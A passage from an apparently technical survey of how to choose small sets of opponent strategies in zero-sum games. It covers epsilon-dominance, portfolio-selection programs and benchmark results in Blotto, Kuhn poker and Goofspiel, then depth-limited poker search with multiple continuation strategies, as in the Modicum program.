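|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −1 | 1 | −101 | −99 |
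| **Row 2** | 1 | −0.8 | −99 | −101 |

Columns b2 and b3 are far worse for the row player than b0 and b1, so an opponent who can choose any column uses only b2 and b3. The row player does best by playing each row half the time, and the value of the game is −100.

Now suppose she trains against {b0, b1} and plays row 1 with probability x. She earns 1 − 2x against b0 and 1.8x − 0.8 against b1. These are equal at x = 9/19, or about 0.47. The released opponent plays b3, which gives her −101 + 18/19, or about −100.05. The pair's exploitability is therefore 1/19, or about 0.05.

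If b2 is added to the set, the opponent no longer has a reason to play b0 or b1 in training. She responds to b2 by always playing row 2, so after release she loses 101 to b3, and her exploitability rises to 1. If b3 is added instead, she always plays row 1 and loses the same amount to b2. She was nearly safe before because b0 and b1 happened to require almost the same balance between the rows as b2 and b3 do.

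Drabent and colleagues call {b0, b1} the best pair and give its exploitability as 0, but the calculation above shows that both claims are wrong. The best pair is {b2, b3}, which has an exploitability of 0 that does not rise when b0 or b1 is added. Their theorem still holds, because it requires only a set that every addition makes worse. Changing −0.8 to −1 would give {b0, b1} an exploitability of 0 as well.

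A jump of 1 is small in a game with a payoff range of 102. But the large numbers aren't essential. The next game has a range of only 4:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Training against the pair {b0, b1} again produces the even mixture, which has an exploitability of 0. Adding either of the other columns to the pair raises the exploitability to 1, a quarter of the range.

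Adding a strategy never makes a repertoire worse, but building a repertoire greedily, one strategy at a time, can miss the best one of a given size. In *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games*, Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2024) study a player who may mix at most k pure strategies against an unrestricted opponent. They prove that the best repertoires of different sizes may have no strategies in common, and that the gain from one more strategy can grow with the size of the repertoire.

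A guessing game with three numbers shows how this can mislead a developer. The player earns 1 if she names the number her opponent has picked. If she can use only one number, she can guarantee nothing, because he can pick another. Adding a second number doesn't help, because he can pick the third. With all three, she can guarantee 1/3 on average. A developer who stopped adding numbers because the second brought no improvement would miss this gain.

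### Games that need many opponents

In some games even the best small portfolio is poor. Suppose the player and her opponent each choose a number from 1 to n, and she loses 1 if the numbers match. Her payoff matrix is the negative of the identity matrix, with −1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. For n = 3 it looks like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
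| **3** | 0 | 0 | −1 |

At equilibrium both players choose evenly among all n numbers, and the value is −1/n.

If a pure portfolio leaves out even one number, she can win every training game by choosing that number. Under pessimistic selection, she always chooses the same missing number. The released opponent then matches it every time, so her exploitability is 1 − 1/n. With a hundred numbers, her exploitability is 0.99 whether she trains against one pure opponent or 99.

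Mixed opponents can do better, but only up to a limit. Drabent and colleagues derive the limit in four steps:

1. A portfolio of k strategies gives a restricted game with k columns, which always has an equilibrium in which the player uses at most k numbers.
2. She must choose at least one of those numbers with probability 1/k or more.
3. The released opponent always picks that number, so she earns at most −1/k.
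4. The value is −1/n, so her pessimistic exploitability is at least 1/k − 1/n = (n − k)/(nk).

The payoff range in this game is 1. Rescaling the payoffs rescales the bound, so in general the bound is (n − k)/(nk) times the payoff range. For n = 100 and k = 10, it is 0.09 times the range.

The bound is exact when k divides n. Ten opponents can split the hundred numbers into blocks of ten, with each opponent choosing evenly within one block. To avoid favouring any of them, the player must put probability 1/10 on each block. At worst, she always chooses the same number within a block, and the released opponent then matches her one time in ten.

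| Number of opponents (n = 100) | Best pure portfolio | Best mixed portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

These figures depend on pessimistic selection. If the solver instead spread her play evenly over the missing numbers, her exploitability would be 1/(n − k) − 1/n, which is only about 0.001 against ten pure opponents. But each further opponent would leave her fewer numbers to hide among, and with 99 opponents her exploitability would again be 0.99.

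A small change to the game can remove the need for a large portfolio. Drabent and colleagues add one new action for the player and one for her opponent. She earns 1 if both use their new actions and 0 if only one does. The game's value rises to 0. Training against an opponent who always uses his new action leads her to use hers, which never loses, so this one-strategy portfolio has an exploitability of 0.

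Giving a new action to the opponent alone can be enough. Suppose that when he plays it, she loses 2 if she chooses the number 1 and 3 if she chooses anything else. She loses at most 1 against his old actions, so an opponent free to use any action always plays the new one. Training against it alone teaches her to choose 1, which is now her equilibrium strategy. In both versions, a developer who knew only the original n actions could not tell that one opponent was enough.

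### Small mixtures that are nearly optimal

An older result seems to contradict these lower bounds. In the 1990s, mathematicians proved that even in a huge zero-sum game, each player has a nearly optimal mixture of relatively few pure strategies. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, state it as follows. If the opponent has c pure strategies, a player can come within ε times the payoff range of the game's value by choosing evenly from a list of k pure strategies, with repeats allowed, as long as

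k ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²).

The proof uses k strategies drawn at random from the player's optimal mixture, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Against any one opponent strategy, the average payoff of the draws falls short of the game's value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). If k exceeds ln(c)/(2ε²), where c is the number of opponent strategies, that probability is less than 1/c, so the expected number of opponent strategies against which the average falls that far short is less than one. Some list of k strategies must therefore average within ε of the value against every opponent strategy.

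| Opponent's pure strategies | ε | Strategies that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 231 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 691 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 1,382 |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 2,764 |

The bound is of little use in small games, where it can exceed the number of strategies available. But it grows slowly with the number of opponent strategies. Squaring that number only doubles the bound on the list's length, although halving the error quadruples it.

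Althöfer found the result independently in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994). According to a review of *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996), his version applies to any mixture, not just an optimal one. A sparse mixture can match the original to within ε against every reply, using a number of strategies proportional to the logarithm divided by ε². The 1996 paper adds an algorithm for computing the sparse mixture.

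In general the list can't be much shorter. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that some large games require this many strategies, up to a constant factor, when the error is measured as a fraction of the game's value. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents a result showing that every two-player game, zero-sum or not, has an approximate equilibrium in which both players use short lists.

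Finding the best mixture of exactly k strategies is still NP-hard, but good mixtures can often be found. Afiouni and colleagues used integer programming on random games and security problems, and even small sets of strategies often achieved about 90% of the full equilibrium value. They also found that requiring equal weights, as Lipton and Young do, can do much worse when k is small. In rock-paper-scissors, a list of three equally weighted actions can reproduce the uniform mixture, but a list of four must repeat an action and loses 1/4 on average to a best response.

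All these results concern the player who mixes the strategies, so they bound the size of his repertoire but not the number of opponents that the player being trained needs. For example, if the opponent in the number-matching game with n = 100 may use only the numbers 1 to 10, she avoids them and he earns 0 instead of 1/100. The restriction lowers his payoff by only 0.01, but training against the same ten numbers can leave her with an exploitability of 0.99.

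In the restricted game, a good repertoire for the opponent keeps the player's training score at most ε above the game's value, but she may score much worse against the strategies he left out. By the same theorem, she also has a nearly optimal mixture of only a few strategies, but an equilibrium of the restricted game need not lead her to it. A training set that protects her therefore has to do more than preserve the value. It is sufficient if, for each strategy the opponent might use after release, some mixture of strategies in the set keeps her score nearly as low, whatever she plays.

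## Selecting opponents by approximate dominance

Game theorists call this condition approximate dominance, or epsilon-dominance when they quantify it. A developer can check it from the payoff table, and it limits how exploitable the player's learned strategy can be.

### Stand-ins for the strategies left out

A set of opponent strategies ε-dominates an opponent strategy j if some mixture p of the set satisfies

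u(x, p) ≤ u(x, j) + ε for every player strategy x.

Here u is the player's payoff, which the opponent wants to keep low. If the opponent plays the mixture p instead of j, the player gets at most ε more. This bound must hold for the same p against all her strategies, but checking her pure ones is enough.

The game in which the equilibrium support made a poor training set is a useful example. With d = 0.1, the player's payoffs are:

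| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Row 2** | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the developer keeps columns 1 and 2. An even mixture of them gives the player 0.55 in the first two rows and 0 in the third, while column 3 gives her 0.5 in every row. The mixture gives her at most 0.05 more than column 3 does, so ε is 0.05. If the developer keeps columns 1 and 3 instead, the best replacement for column 2 is a mixture of 10% column 1 and 90% column 3. In row 1 this mixture gives the player 0.55, while column 2 gives her 0.1, so ε is 0.45.

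### Why a small ε means low exploitability

Drabent and colleagues prove that if a portfolio ε-dominates all the opponent's strategies, its pessimistic exploitability is at most ε. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let x be any equilibrium strategy for the player in the restricted game, and let w be that game's value. Then x earns at least w against every mixture of the portfolio.
2. After release, the opponent plays some strategy j. The portfolio contains a stand-in p for j, and x earns at most ε more against p than against j.
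3. Since x earns at least w against p, it earns at least w − ε against j.
4. Restricting the opponent can't hurt the player, so w is at least v, the value of the full game. She therefore earns at least v − ε, and her exploitability is at most ε.

The argument works for any equilibrium of the restricted game, so it covers pessimistic selection and every other rule.

Step 3 also gives a sharper limit. Exploitability is at most ε − (w − v), where w − v is the amount by which the player's training score exceeds the value of the full game. In the example, this limit equals the pessimistic exploitability for every set:

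| Opponent set | Smallest ε | Training score minus value | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Column 3 alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Columns 1 and 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Columns 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Choosing the two opponents with the lowest joint ε gives the best pair. Choosing a single opponent by lowest ε gives column 3, although column 1 would leave the player less exploitable. A low ε is enough to ensure low exploitability, but it isn't necessary. For example, in the number-matching game with an extra action for each player, training against the extra action alone gives an exploitability of 0, even though ε is 1.

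### Greedy elimination

The idea comes from work on shrinking games, where game theorists had long deleted strategies that are worse than some mixture of the others against every reply. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that a single linear program can test for this. In *Iterated Weaker-than-Weak Dominance*, Cheng and Wellman (2007) also allowed deleting a strategy that is better than the mixture by up to a fixed amount. They stated that an equilibrium of the smaller game is then an approximate equilibrium of the original, in which no player can gain more than that amount by switching. Their result also covers games that are not zero-sum.

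If a developer deletes strategies in several rounds, the error bounds add up, because a later round may delete a strategy that an earlier one relied on as a stand-in. Deleting a group at once avoids this, since all the stand-ins come from the strategies that remain. There are usually too many groups to test, so Cheng and Wellman's Greedy-K computes the smallest ε for deleting each strategy on its own, picks the K strategies with the lowest values, and then computes the ε for deleting them together.

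The method was tested on a two-player version of a travel-trading competition with 27 strategies, all variants of one trading program. It could delete nine strategies without introducing any error. Deleting eight more gave an upper bound on the error of 169 when the method removed one strategy at a time and 78 when it removed two at a time, although both versions deleted the same eight. The actual errors were often zero.

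Greedy-K can delete the wrong strategies when some are similar. Suppose the three-column game also has an exact copy of column 1. Deleting only column 1 or only its copy gives an ε of 0, because the other can replace it. Deleting only column 3 gives an ε of 0.05. Greedy-K with K = 2 therefore deletes column 1 and its copy and keeps columns 2 and 3, which leaves an ε of 0.45. Deleting the copy and column 3 would have left an ε of 0.05.

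### Two programs for choosing a portfolio

Drabent and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing whole sets. They write the choice as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a quantity under linear constraints while limiting some of the variables to whole numbers. Their program for pure portfolios works as follows:

- For each opponent strategy, a variable is 1 if the portfolio includes the strategy and 0 if it does not. These variables must add up to k.
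- For each opponent strategy, a list of weights describes its stand-in. The weights add up to 1, and only strategies in the portfolio can have a positive weight.
- For each opponent strategy and each player action, the stand-in can give the player at most ε more than the strategy it replaces.

The program minimises ε and returns the chosen strategies and an upper bound on their exploitability. A strategy in the portfolio represents itself with no error.

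In the program for mixed portfolios, the probabilities that define the k strategies are also variables. If a stand-in could be a mixture of these strategies, those probabilities would be multiplied by the unknown mixing weights, and the constraints would no longer be linear. Drabent and colleagues therefore require each of the opponent's pure strategies to have a single portfolio strategy as its stand-in. For each possible pairing, a variable equal to 0 or 1 records whether the portfolio strategy is assigned to the pure strategy. When it is 0, a large constant switches off the corresponding payoff constraint.

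This simplification has a cost that Drabent and colleagues overlook. They state that the mixed program's ε is never higher than the pure program's, but a game with two rows and three columns is a counterexample:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

For k = 2, the pure program keeps columns 1 and 2. Their even mixture is equivalent to column 3, so ε is 0. The mixed program has to cover three columns with two representatives, and its smallest possible ε is 1/4. Training against either portfolio still leads the player to mix the rows evenly, which is safe, so the mixed program gives a worse guarantee here but not a worse strategy.

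Minimising ε can also produce a more exploitable player. In rock-paper-scissors with k = 2, one optimal solution to the mixed program is the pair always-Paper and (1/3, 0, 2/3). Its ε is 2/3, and the player it trains has an exploitability of 5/9. The pair (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) has a larger ε of 1, but the player it trains has an exploitability of only 1/3.

### Scoring a portfolio exactly

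A separate evaluation program computes a portfolio's pessimistic exploitability. Its inputs are the portfolio and the value of the restricted game, which an ordinary linear program can find. Its variables are the player's strategy, a set of 0-or-1 variables that pick one reply for the released opponent, and the player's payoff against that reply. The player's strategy must earn at least the restricted game's value against every portfolio strategy, so it has to be an equilibrium strategy of the restricted game. The program minimises the payoff to find the worst strategy the player could learn and the reply that exploits it. The exploitability is the value of the full game minus this minimum payoff.

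This calculation needs only ordinary linear programs, with no whole-number variables. For each opponent reply, one program finds the equilibrium strategy that does worst against it, and the lowest of those results is the answer. Scoring a given portfolio therefore takes polynomial time in the size of the payoff table, even though finding the best portfolio is NP-hard.

### Results on random games

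Drabent and colleagues tested the pure program on 100 random games of sizes 5, 10 and 15. They changed it to find the smallest portfolio for a chosen ε, then measured that portfolio's pessimistic exploitability. On average, the exploitability was less than half of ε. The portfolio needed also shrank quickly as ε increased. Exploitability should be somewhat lower than ε, because ε has to hold for every strategy the player could use, while exploitability depends only on the ones she might learn.

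In another test, on 100 random games with 25 actions per player, both programs achieved a lower ε than Greedy-K. The mixed program did better than the pure one, and the differences shrank as the portfolio grew. The pure program could not do worse than Greedy-K, because both return pure portfolios and the program finds the one with the lowest ε. The test therefore shows only how large the advantage is. It also measures ε rather than exploitability, so it doesn't establish that the player ends up less exploitable.

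### Blotto

The benchmark games allow a comparison by exploitability. Drabent and colleagues compared their programs with three other methods:

- Double oracle, which adds best responses until the opponent's set is large enough.
- Gradient clustering, which shifts a base strategy in k directions taken from the updates of an equilibrium-finding algorithm.
- Random mixtures, which tend to be close to uniform.

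They ran the randomized methods with 50 random seeds and averaged the results. They also searched by brute force for the best pure portfolio wherever they could.

The table below gives exploitability under Regret Matching+ in Blotto with three fields. Each cell lists the results for portfolios of one, two and three strategies. The highest possible exploitability is 1.

| Method | 6 coins | 7 coins | 8 coins |
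|---|---|---|---|
| Best pure portfolio | 0.27, 0.30, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.27, 0.15 | 0.32, 0.29, 0.18 |
| Pure program | 0.71, 0.75, 0.24 | 0.40, 1, 0.15 | 0.57, 1, 0.18 |
| Mixed program | 0.24, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.09, 0.56, 0.55 | 0.08, 0.23, 0.35 |
| Double oracle | 0.33, 0.67, 0.88 | 0.40, 0.40, 1 | 0.57, 1, 1 |
| Gradient clustering | 1, 0.96, 0.86 | 1, 0.98, 0.92 | 1, 0.97, 0.90 |
| Random mixtures | 1, 0.96, 0.94 | 1, 0.99, 0.99 | 1, 0.98, 0.96 |

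The mixed program gives the best single opponent in all three versions. With three opponents, the pure program matches the best pure portfolio in every version and scores better than the mixed program, 0.15 to 0.55 with seven coins. Larger portfolios often score worse. With seven coins, the mixed program's exploitability rises from 0.09 to 0.56 when its portfolio can include a second strategy. With six coins, double oracle's rises from 0.33 to 0.88 over three portfolio sizes. The lowest achievable ε never rises as the portfolio grows, so in these cases the player becomes more exploitable even though the guarantee stays the same or improves.

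Drabent and colleagues say that the mixed program consistently does as well as or better than the pure portfolio with the lowest pessimistic exploitability. But with seven coins under Regret Matching+, the pure portfolio beats the mixed program in both cases, scoring 0.47 with two opponents and 0.50 with three.

Under pessimistic selection, most of the Blotto scores are 1. The mixed program scores 0.67 and 0.33 with two and three opponents in the six-coin game, but 1 at every set size with seven or eight coins. The pure program scores 1 throughout, so its ε must be at least 1, which guarantees nothing because the player can't lose more than 1 anyway. Brute force found sets of three pure strategies that minimising ε missed, with pessimistic scores of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33 in the three versions of the game.

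In these versions of Blotto, a single opponent always has a pessimistic score of 1. At least one fixed placement of coins is a best response to that opponent, so it is an equilibrium strategy of the restricted game. But these versions have no pure equilibrium, so every fixed placement, including this one, loses to some other placement.

The low scores for single opponents under Regret Matching+ come from ties. If several placements do equally well against the opponent, the solver gives them equal probability, and this mixture is harder to exploit. Placements rarely tie exactly against a random mixture, so the player learns one fixed placement and scores 1.

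### Kuhn poker, Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo

The differences are smaller in Kuhn poker, which Drabent and colleagues tested with four bet sizes. These are again the scores under Regret Matching+ for one, two and three opponents:

| Method | Bet 1.5 | Bet 2 | Bet 2.5 | Bet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pure portfolio | 0.05, 0.01, – | 0.02, 0, – | 0.05, 0, – | 0.08, 0, – |
| Pure program | 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.07, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0, 0.04 | 0.08, 0, 0.07 |
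| Mixed program | 0.05, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.07, 0, 0 | 0.03, 0, 0.06 | 0, 0, 0.04 |
| Double oracle | 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.07, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.11 |
| Gradient clustering | 0.26, 0.17, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.25, 0.08, 0.05 |
| Random mixtures | 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.31, 0.27, 0.24 |

With two opponents, both programs reach 0 for every bet size except 1.5. Adding a third opponent raises their scores again for the two largest bets. Gradient clustering does much better here than in Blotto, and with three opponents and a bet of 3 it scores lower than both double oracle and the pure program.

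The pessimistic results are similar, but two of the published figures must be wrong. The published exploitability of the pure program's single opponent is 0 for bets of 2.5 and 3, but a brute-force search shows that the lowest possible value for any single pure opponent is 0.12 and 0.17, respectively.

In the three-card version of Goofspiel, players bid for prizes that appear in a known order. Oshi-Zumo is another bidding game, in which they spend coins to push a token along a board. The pessimistic scores for one, two and three opponents are:

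| Method | Goofspiel | Oshi-Zumo |
|---|---|---|
| Pure program | 1, 0.50, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Mixed program | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Double oracle | 1, 0, – | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient clustering | 0.06, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.62, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Random mixtures | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The mixed program's perfect scores in Goofspiel are weak evidence for it, because a single random mixture does equally well. Goofspiel has a pure equilibrium in which players bid their highest card for the highest prize, their second highest for the next, and so on. A player can therefore learn one fixed plan and still be safe, which is impossible in Blotto. The pure program does badly with one opponent because many candidates have the same ε of 1, so it can't use ε to choose between them. Its result for three opponents is doubtful. The pessimistic score is 0 and the score under Regret Matching+ is 0.08, but the pessimistic score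 can't be lower for the same portfolio and an exact equilibrium.

### Larger games

Both selection programs need the whole payoff table. For the second player in Kuhn poker, the pure program has 64 whole-number variables and 64 × 64 = 4,096 stand-in weights, which is manageable. In the similar one-card game with ten cards, each player has about a million pure strategies, so the program would need about a trillion weights. Brute force becomes impractical much sooner, and its search for three opponents in Kuhn poker did not finish. Drabent and colleagues say their programs don't scale directly to the games where portfolios matter most, and present them as a benchmark for faster methods.

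Such a benchmark can show how much those faster methods could improve. An earlier workshop paper, *In the Search for Optimal Portfolios of Counterstrategies*, had found that a recent scalable heuristic produced portfolios "very far from the optimum" in small games. The Blotto results show a similar gap, with gradient clustering at 0.86 or above and the best pure portfolios at 0.32 or below. Drabent and Lisý have since published *Direct Optimization of Portfolios of Counter Strategies*, which Czech Technical University's *Publications* lists in the proceedings of a 2025 conference.

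Other methods avoid the full table by computing payoffs only as needed. For example, *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026), a variant of double oracle, requires a way to compute the payoff for a given pair of strategies. Its guarantees assume exact payoffs, so they may not hold when payoffs are estimated from sample games.

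## Opponent sets inside search: poker and other hidden-information games

The payoff table for full-size poker is too large to write out, so developers of poker programs can't use these selection methods. Instead, strong poker programs search during play, looking a few moves ahead and working out a strategy for that part of the hand. Where the search stops, the program must estimate how the hand will turn out, which depends on how the opponent plays the rest of it. Some programs account for this uncertainty by considering a small set of opponent strategies.

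### Why one value per position is not enough

A chess program gives each position at the end of its search a single number that estimates the result if both sides play perfectly from there. If those numbers are exact, the search finds a perfect move, but Brown and colleagues show that in games with hidden information even exact numbers can be useless.

Their example is Rock-Paper-Scissors+, the game with doubled stakes for Scissors that came up under equilibrium selection. They treat it as a sequential game. The player chooses first and hides her choice, and then the opponent chooses. Her payoffs are:

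| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Every choice earns 0 against the equilibrium mixture of 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors. A search that stops after the player's move therefore values all three resulting positions at 0, so always playing Scissors scores the same as the 40/40/20 mixture. But always playing Scissors loses 2 per game to Rock. The positions are worth 0 only if the opponent keeps to his equilibrium mixture, and he would abandon it if the player always chose Scissors.

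A simplified poker hand shows what is missing. Suppose the search stops just after the player bets. The opponent can't see whether her hand is strong or weak, and he will go on either to call most bets or to fold to most of them. Her average winnings in chips are:

| | He mostly calls | He mostly folds |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong hand** | 6 | 2 |
| **Weak hand** | −4 | 2 |

If a fraction p of her bets are with strong hands, she earns 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4 on average against calling and 2 against folding. When 80% of her bets are strong, he does better to fold, and betting a weak hand earns her 2. When only 40% are strong, he does better to call, and betting the same weak hand costs her 4. No single value for betting the weak hand is right in both cases. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem,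 which is that a position's value depends on what each player believes about the hidden information and about the other players' beliefs.

### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown and colleagues' remedy, called multi-valued states, gives the opponent one extra decision where the search stops. The opponent picks from a short list of continuation strategies, each a fixed way of playing the rest of the game. The searched game then ends, and the players receive the average payoff that this choice would produce. Each position where the search stops therefore needs one value for every continuation strategy.

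The opponent must make the same choice in all the positions he can't tell apart, which game theorists call an information set. If he reaches information set I, the player's value there is

value(I) = min over n of Σ w(h) · u(h, n).

The sum covers every position h in I. The weight w(h) is the probability of being in that position, given that he has reached I, and u(h, n) is her payoff if he continues with strategy n. In the poker hand, the formula gives the smaller of 10p − 4 and 2, so the search accounts for the fact that he will call if she bluffs too often.

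Without the rule, the opponent would call the player's weak hands and fold to her strong ones, as if he could see her cards. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, he would always pick the winning reply. The player would then always play Rock, because it would lose only 1, while Paper or Scissors would lose 2. With the rule and three continuation strategies (always Rock, always Paper and always Scissors), the searched game is equivalent to the full game, and its solution is to play Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%.

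### The sufficiency result

With enough continuation strategies, the method is exact. Brown and colleagues prove that any solution of the searched part of a two-player zero-sum game belongs to an equilibrium of the full game under these conditions:

- The player has followed an equilibrium strategy up to the start of the search.
- For each position where the search stops, she knows what that same equilibrium strategy would earn from there against every pure strategy of the opponent.
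- For each of the opponent's information sets at the start of the search, she knows the most he could earn there against her equilibrium strategy.

The proof relies on the opponent being able to play the rest of the game in any way by mixing pure strategies. Against such an opponent, the player can't do better than her equilibrium strategy, so whatever the search returns must do as well as that strategy in the full game. The third condition lets the search cap what the opponent can earn in each information set, so he can't gain by having played differently earlier to reach a part of the game where her new strategy is weak.

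No program for a large game meets these conditions. Nobody has an exact equilibrium for full-size no-limit poker, and the list of pure continuations is far too long. Even in Battleships on a 5 × 5 board with two ships of two squares each, a search one move deep would have about 10²⁵ non-redundant pure continuations, according to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025). In practice, developers replace the equilibrium with a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game computed in advance, and let the opponent choose from a handful of continuations. The theorem doesn't limit how exploitable the result can be.

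### How ten strategies become 10¹⁰⁰

Even a few continuation strategies give the opponent many combined strategies, because he chooses separately in each information set. If he has ten continuation strategies and the search ends in 100 of his information sets, he has 10¹⁰⁰ combined strategies. For example, he can switch to folding more often with a weak hand and raising more often with a strong one. The solver never has to list the combinations, because it handles each information set separately and needs only ten values per position.

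The restricted opponent in Drabent and colleagues' work picks one strategy for the entire game, so ten continuation strategies are not a portfolio of ten in their sense. Their lower bounds for a portfolio of k strategies therefore don't apply directly to a search with k continuations.

But all 10¹⁰⁰ combinations are made from parts of the same ten plans, so if none of the ten ever bluffs in the last betting round, no combination does either. Milec and colleagues ran into this limit in Leduc poker with a portfolio of only two strategies, one that always checks or folds and one that always bets or calls. Their search couldn't find an unexploitable strategy, which they attribute to the small portfolio.

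### Biasing the blueprint

Brown and colleagues use two methods to build the list. The simpler, the bias approach, changes the opponent's blueprint strategy in a few fixed ways. For example, to make an opponent who folds more, they multiply every folding probability by ten, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 50% and raises 40%, the biased version folds 53% of the time, calls 26% and raises 21%. Their poker program uses four continuation strategies in the second betting round: the unchanged blueprint and versions biased towards folding, towards checking and calling, and towards betting and raising.

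They justify this by noting that if the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, the biased versions would still be best responses to it. A player who mixes actions at equilibrium earns the same from each, so he loses nothing by changing the proportions as long as his opponent doesn't adjust. The biased strategies are therefore plausible ways for a good opponent to play, and they exploit a player who departs from equilibrium.

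Rock-Paper-Scissors+ shows how much the choice of biases matters. Multiplying Rock's probability in the equilibrium mixture by ten gives 87% Rock, 9% Paper and 4% Scissors. Every reply breaks even against the equilibrium part of this mixture, so the player wins against it on average exactly when she wins against always-Rock. The same holds for Paper and Scissors. If the solver may return any equilibrium of the searched game, the results are:

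| Continuation strategies | Strategies the player might learn | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium only | Any | 2 |
| Equilibrium, Rock-biased, Paper-biased | Any that at least breaks even against Rock and Paper | 2 |
| Equilibrium and all three biased versions | Only 40/40/20 | 0 |

With two of the biases, the player may still learn to always play Paper, which beats Rock and ties with Paper but loses 2 to Scissors. Adding the third bias removes this problem, even though none of the biased strategies is close to a pure strategy.

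However, multiplying the blueprint's probabilities can't introduce an action that the blueprint never takes. In the three-column game, the opponent's only equilibrium strategy is column 3, so every biased version of an exact equilibrium is also column 3. The list would then contain the same strategy several times, and the player could still learn the bad row. A rough blueprint may be less vulnerable if it gives some probability to actions outside the equilibrium.

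### Generating responses by self-play

The second method, the self-generative approach, builds the list from the player's own weaknesses:

1. Start with the opponent's blueprint as the only continuation strategy.
2. Solve the searched part of the game, which gives the player a strategy for it.
3. Compute an approximate best response for the opponent, assuming that she uses this strategy as far as the search goes and her blueprint afterwards.
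4. Add the best response to the list and solve again, until the list is long enough.

Step 3 takes relatively little computation because the player's strategy is fixed, so the opponent faces an ordinary decision problem rather than a game. Brown and colleagues use this procedure, which resembles double oracle, to produce ten continuation strategies for the first betting round.

Step 3 can also produce responses that are too strong. The player's blueprint is only approximate, so a best response may exploit mistakes that she won't make in the real game, where she will search again before acting. If the search counted those profits in full, she would play too cautiously. Brown and colleagues therefore "weaken" the generated strategies. If a new strategy earns 5 chips in an information set and the opponent's blueprint earns 3, they subtract 2 from the new strategy's payoff in every position of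 that set. The new strategy no longer has an overall advantage, but it still does better in some positions than in others, which is the information the search needs. They also suggest a cruder alternative, deducting a small percentage of the pot.

### How many continuation strategies poker needs

Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in a shortened form of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round, which makes it possible to compute exact best responses. They tested how well the program replied to an opening bet of three quarters of the pot when its blueprint covered only bets of half the pot and the whole pot. They estimated the values for each position at the end of the first betting round by averaging the values that followed the two bets in the blueprint.

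With one continuation strategy, the search was more exploitable than a standard method that does no search and randomly treats the three-quarter bet as one of the two known sizes. With more strategies, it became clearly less exploitable than that method. With 16, its exploitability was close to that of a program whose blueprint had included the bet from the start. Solving to the end of the game would have done slightly better, but the part of the game to solve would have been about 10,000 times as large.

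This is the most direct evidence that a short list of opponent strategies can be enough. But it covers only one opening bet in one shortened game, and the list came from the self-generative method, so it provides little evidence about how well biased blueprints would do.

### Modicum's matches

For full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Brown and colleagues built a program called Modicum. Computing its blueprint took 700 core hours (hours on one processor core), and it plays on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory, taking about 20 seconds per hand. It searches to the end of the current round during the first two betting rounds, and to the end of the game during the last two.

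Its opponents were two earlier competition winners, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which look up their moves in precomputed tables. Baby Tartanian8 had taken about two million core hours to compute and Slumbot about 250,000. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
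| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Most of the improvement against Baby Tartanian8 came from search itself, which gained 47. The continuation strategies gained another 16, which turned a loss into a narrow win. Against Slumbot they gained 12, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out chance.

How the program estimates the values also matters. In the second betting round, Modicum normally plays out sample hands with each of the four continuation strategies. Brown and colleagues tried replacing this with a small neural network that predicts all four values at once. With the network, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10, about the same as with one value per position. They consider this slightly worse than playing out hands but still strong. In this match, though, the network's errors offset roughly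 all of the gain from using four values instead of one.

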